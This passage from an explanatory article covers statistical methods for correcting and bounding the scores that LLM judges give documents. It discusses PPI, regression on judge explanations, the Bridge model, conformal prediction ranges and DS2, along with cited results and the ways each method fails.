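The shared correction made the estimate worse, and its interval did not indicate a problem. PPI++ gave the correct direction but overestimated the lead.

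Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the models before sharing a correction, but a shared correction can still be wrong when the models pass this check. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points below the other model when the two were almost equal. The same problem could arise when a correction is shared between collections of documents. If a judge misses more harm in polished prose, for example, error rates estimated on forum posts won't hold for news articles.

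### Correcting single documents

Subtracting 0.4 from every score doesn't change the order of the documents. To correct documents individually, a team can fit a regression that predicts human scores from the judge's output. In *Quantitative LLM Judges*, Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025) had a judge write an explanation and a score for each text. They turned the explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fitted

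predicted human score = constant + weight × judge's score + weights × embedding

With 859 human-scored summaries, this correction reduced the mean squared error of Prometheus, a small model built for judging, from 6.35 to 2.63 on a seven-point scale. But the rank correlation with human scores fell from 0.32 to 0.29, so the correction did not improve the ranking of the summaries.

Most of the improvement must come from correcting the overall level and spread of the scores. The predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.32 with the human scores. If the regression was well calibrated, its squared error was (1 − 0.32²) times the variance of the human scores, so that variance was about 2.9. Predicting the average human score for every summary would then also have given a squared error of about 2.9, only slightly worse than the regression's. On a set of chatbot answers, however, the rank correlation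 rose from 0.15 to 0.24, so the explanations can contain some information that the score leaves out.

A regression like this is useful for a project with a fixed cutoff, but the cutoff may have to change. When the correlation is weak, the predictions stay close to the average. Here their standard deviation would be only about half a point, so a rule such as "keep everything at 6 or above" might keep almost nothing.

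*Bridge*, a statistical model from Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, uses named features of the text instead of an embedding. It treats each rating as a rounded version of an underlying score and relates the two underlying scores like this:

judge's score = β × people's score + γ × feature

The features can include length, creativity and formatting, each with its own γ. The software works out the judge's underlying score from its probabilities for each rating, then uses human ratings to estimate β and γ. Suppose β is 1 and γ for length is −0.5, with length measured in standard deviations from the average. If an answer of average length and one two standard deviations longer both have an underlying judge score of 1, their estimated human scores are 1 and 2. This correction can change how answers rank, unlike subtracting the same constant from every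 score.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested six judges on answers rated by people and on Chatbot Arena votes. Correcting the judgments with 20 to 320 human labels made them more accurate and better calibrated, even without features. With features and more data, they found that all six judges rated long answers lower than people did. On Chatbot Arena, all six also valued creative, engaging answers less than the voters did, and bold text more.

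Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and recent judges' verdicts. A judge that is neutral about length will underrate long answers compared with people who like them, which could explain the result on length despite the older view that judges favour long answers. Whether this underrating is a fault depends on the criterion. Correcting alignment scores towards Chatbot Arena votes, for example, would raise the scores of long, entertaining answers, which may be no better aligned.

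The estimates also depend on which features the team includes. If the team leaves out one that matters, such as confident wording, some of its effect can show up in the estimates for the other features.

### Giving a range instead of a number

A team that can't correct a score may still be able to estimate how far off it could be. One method is conformal prediction, which uses a sample of documents scored by both the judge and humans. If the sample has 99 documents, the team calculates the gap between the two scores for each, sorts the gaps, and takes the 90th smallest. If that gap is 1 point, the range for each new document is its score plus or minus 1. The neighbourhood document, which scored 4, would have a range of 3 to 5.

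The range will contain the human score for at least 90% of new documents on average, however bad the judge is, as long as the labelled and new documents are random draws from the same collection. A bad judge just gets wide ranges. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, a study for the ICML 2026 conference, tried this on SummEval, a standard set of machine-written summaries with human scores from 1 to 5. They used 240 summaries and four judges, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. With a 90% target, the ranges contained this many of the five possible scores on average:

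| Criterion | Judge with the narrowest ranges | Judge with the widest ranges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Coherence | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Consistency with the article | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Fluency | 4.8 | 5.0 |

All the ranges met the 90% target, but a range of 1 to 5 gives no information. Gupta and Kumar conclude that judges can't reliably score fluency or consistency.

That conclusion is too strong for fluency. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, used conformal methods that first learn how human scores relate to the judge's token probabilities. For GPT-4o mini's fluency scores on SummEval, one method gave ranges only 0.92 points wide, and they contained the human score 89% of the time. The judge's raw fluency scores differed from the human scores by about 2 points on average, and a range of ±2 around a score of 3 covers the whole scale.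 Much of the width of Gupta and Kumar's ranges could therefore come from the judge's severity, which a team can correct.

Using the middle of each range as the score reduced the mean squared error for fluency from 3.91 to 0.44, but the rank correlation with human scores was only about 0.33. People gave nearly all of these summaries similar fluency scores, so predictions can be close to the human scores without ranking the summaries well. The same method's ranges for coherence were 2.3 to 2.6 points wide, more than half the scale. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) tested eight conformal methods on a judge that handles images and text, and three gave ranges that covered nearly the whole scale.

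Gupta and Kumar suggest sending documents with wide ranges to human readers, because scores with wider ranges tended to have larger errors (a rank correlation of 0.58 over all judges and criteria). But their method adds the same margin to all of a judge's scores on a criterion, so the width varies only when a range is cut off at the end of the scale. With a margin of 2 on a five-point scale, the range for a score of 3 covers all five values, and the range for a score of 5 covers three. Within single criteria, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.34. The width therefore mostly shows how hard a criterion is to score, and is a weak guide to how hard a particular document is to score.

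The 90% is also an average over the collection. If a tenth of the documents are contentious, the ranges could contain the human score for 95% of the others but only 45% of the contentious ones.

### Correcting scores without human labels

Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, try to correct scores using only the scores themselves. Their method, DS2, estimates a score transition matrix, whose entry (i, j) is the probability that the judge gives score j to a document whose true score is i. For a perfect judge, the matrix would have 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

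The method compares each document with its two nearest neighbours, the documents with the most similar embeddings. It assumes that all three have the same true score, so any difference between their scores must be the judge's error. Suppose a judge labels documents good or bad and is wrong at the same rate e in both directions. Two neighbours get different labels when the judge is wrong about exactly one of them, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). If 18% of neighbouring pairs get different labels, e is 10%. Having six scores and unequal error rates adds many more unknowns, so the software also uses how often all three documents get the same score.

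The matrix gives an estimate of how many documents at each score are scored wrongly. The software picks the documents whose scores are least consistent with those of their neighbours and replaces each score with the one implied by the neighbours. It limits the number of changes, because otherwise many high scores would drop to the most common score, usually 3.

Pang and colleagues scored 300,000 chatbot training examples from 0 to 5, selected 10,000 using the scores and a measure of variety, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on those 10,000. The table shows the trained model's average result on five benchmarks of knowledge, truthfulness, reasoning and languages.

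| Judge | Original scores | Corrected scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.2 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.2 | 61.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.7 | 61.1 |

Random selection gave 57.4 and the full set gave 57.7, so the correction added less than the selection did. The correction also helped two other selection methods, so its gain is less likely to be due to chance. But the gain could come entirely from reducing random error. Replacing a score that disagrees with its neighbours has much the same effect as averaging over similar documents, and a small rater also averages in this way.

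One of DS2's two assumptions is that neighbours have the same true score. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in wording can make an answer wrong, but argue that their scores also cover qualities such as rarity and that a few bad matches average out. The assumption is riskier when scoring for safety, because a text that recommends a dangerous act and one that warns against it could have very similar embeddings.

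The other assumption is that the judge's errors depend only on the document's true score. Most of the evidence is against this. A halo effect would make errors depend on how clearly a text is written. Maia Polo and colleagues found that errors vary with length and formatting, and Fiedler's judges made different errors on different models' answers.

Comparing the scores of similar documents doesn't reveal the errors they share, and these are the errors that matter most. For example, if a judge overrates every joke about the end of the world by two points, and the jokes are each other's nearest neighbours, their scores will agree and the estimated error will be zero.

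*Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reused the correction to split the same collection into examples scoring 0 to 2 and examples scoring 3 to 5. GPT-4o-mini then combined and rewrote the low-scoring examples, so a wrong score did less harm than it would have if the example had been deleted. Models trained on 54,888 rewritten examples did better on average than models trained on the full collection. Most of the gain came from the rewriting, though, so this is little evidence that the corrected scores were right. Yang and colleagues describe those scores as estimates, not verified quality labels.

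### When the judge or the documents change

A new version of the judge can have different errors, so every correction must be refitted. If the team has kept its human-scored documents, it can run the new judge on them and refit without new human scores. For new documents, however, most methods also need new human scores.

| Method | What it needs | What it corrects | How it fails on new documents |
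| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPI and PPI++ | Human scores for a random sample | An average | The average error changes |
| Rogan–Gladen | Human yes-or-no labels of both kinds | A percentage | The judge's error rates change |
| Regression on the judge's output | Roughly a hundred human scores or more | Each document's score, mostly its level | The link between explanations and human scores changes |
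| Bridge | Human ratings; more if it uses features | Each document's score | A feature that the model leaves out becomes common |
| Conformal ranges | Human scores for a random sample | Nothing, but it gives each document a range | Fewer ranges contain the human score than promised |
| DS2 | Scores and embeddings for many documents | Single documents that disagree with their neighbours | Neighbours share the judge's error or differ in true score |

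None of these methods detects when its correction has gone out of date, so a team has to keep collecting some human scores. In the clarity example, the original correction used 200 documents, and the differences between human and judge scores had a standard deviation of 1. With 50 new human scores, the team would detect a half-point change in the judge's average error about 88% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level.
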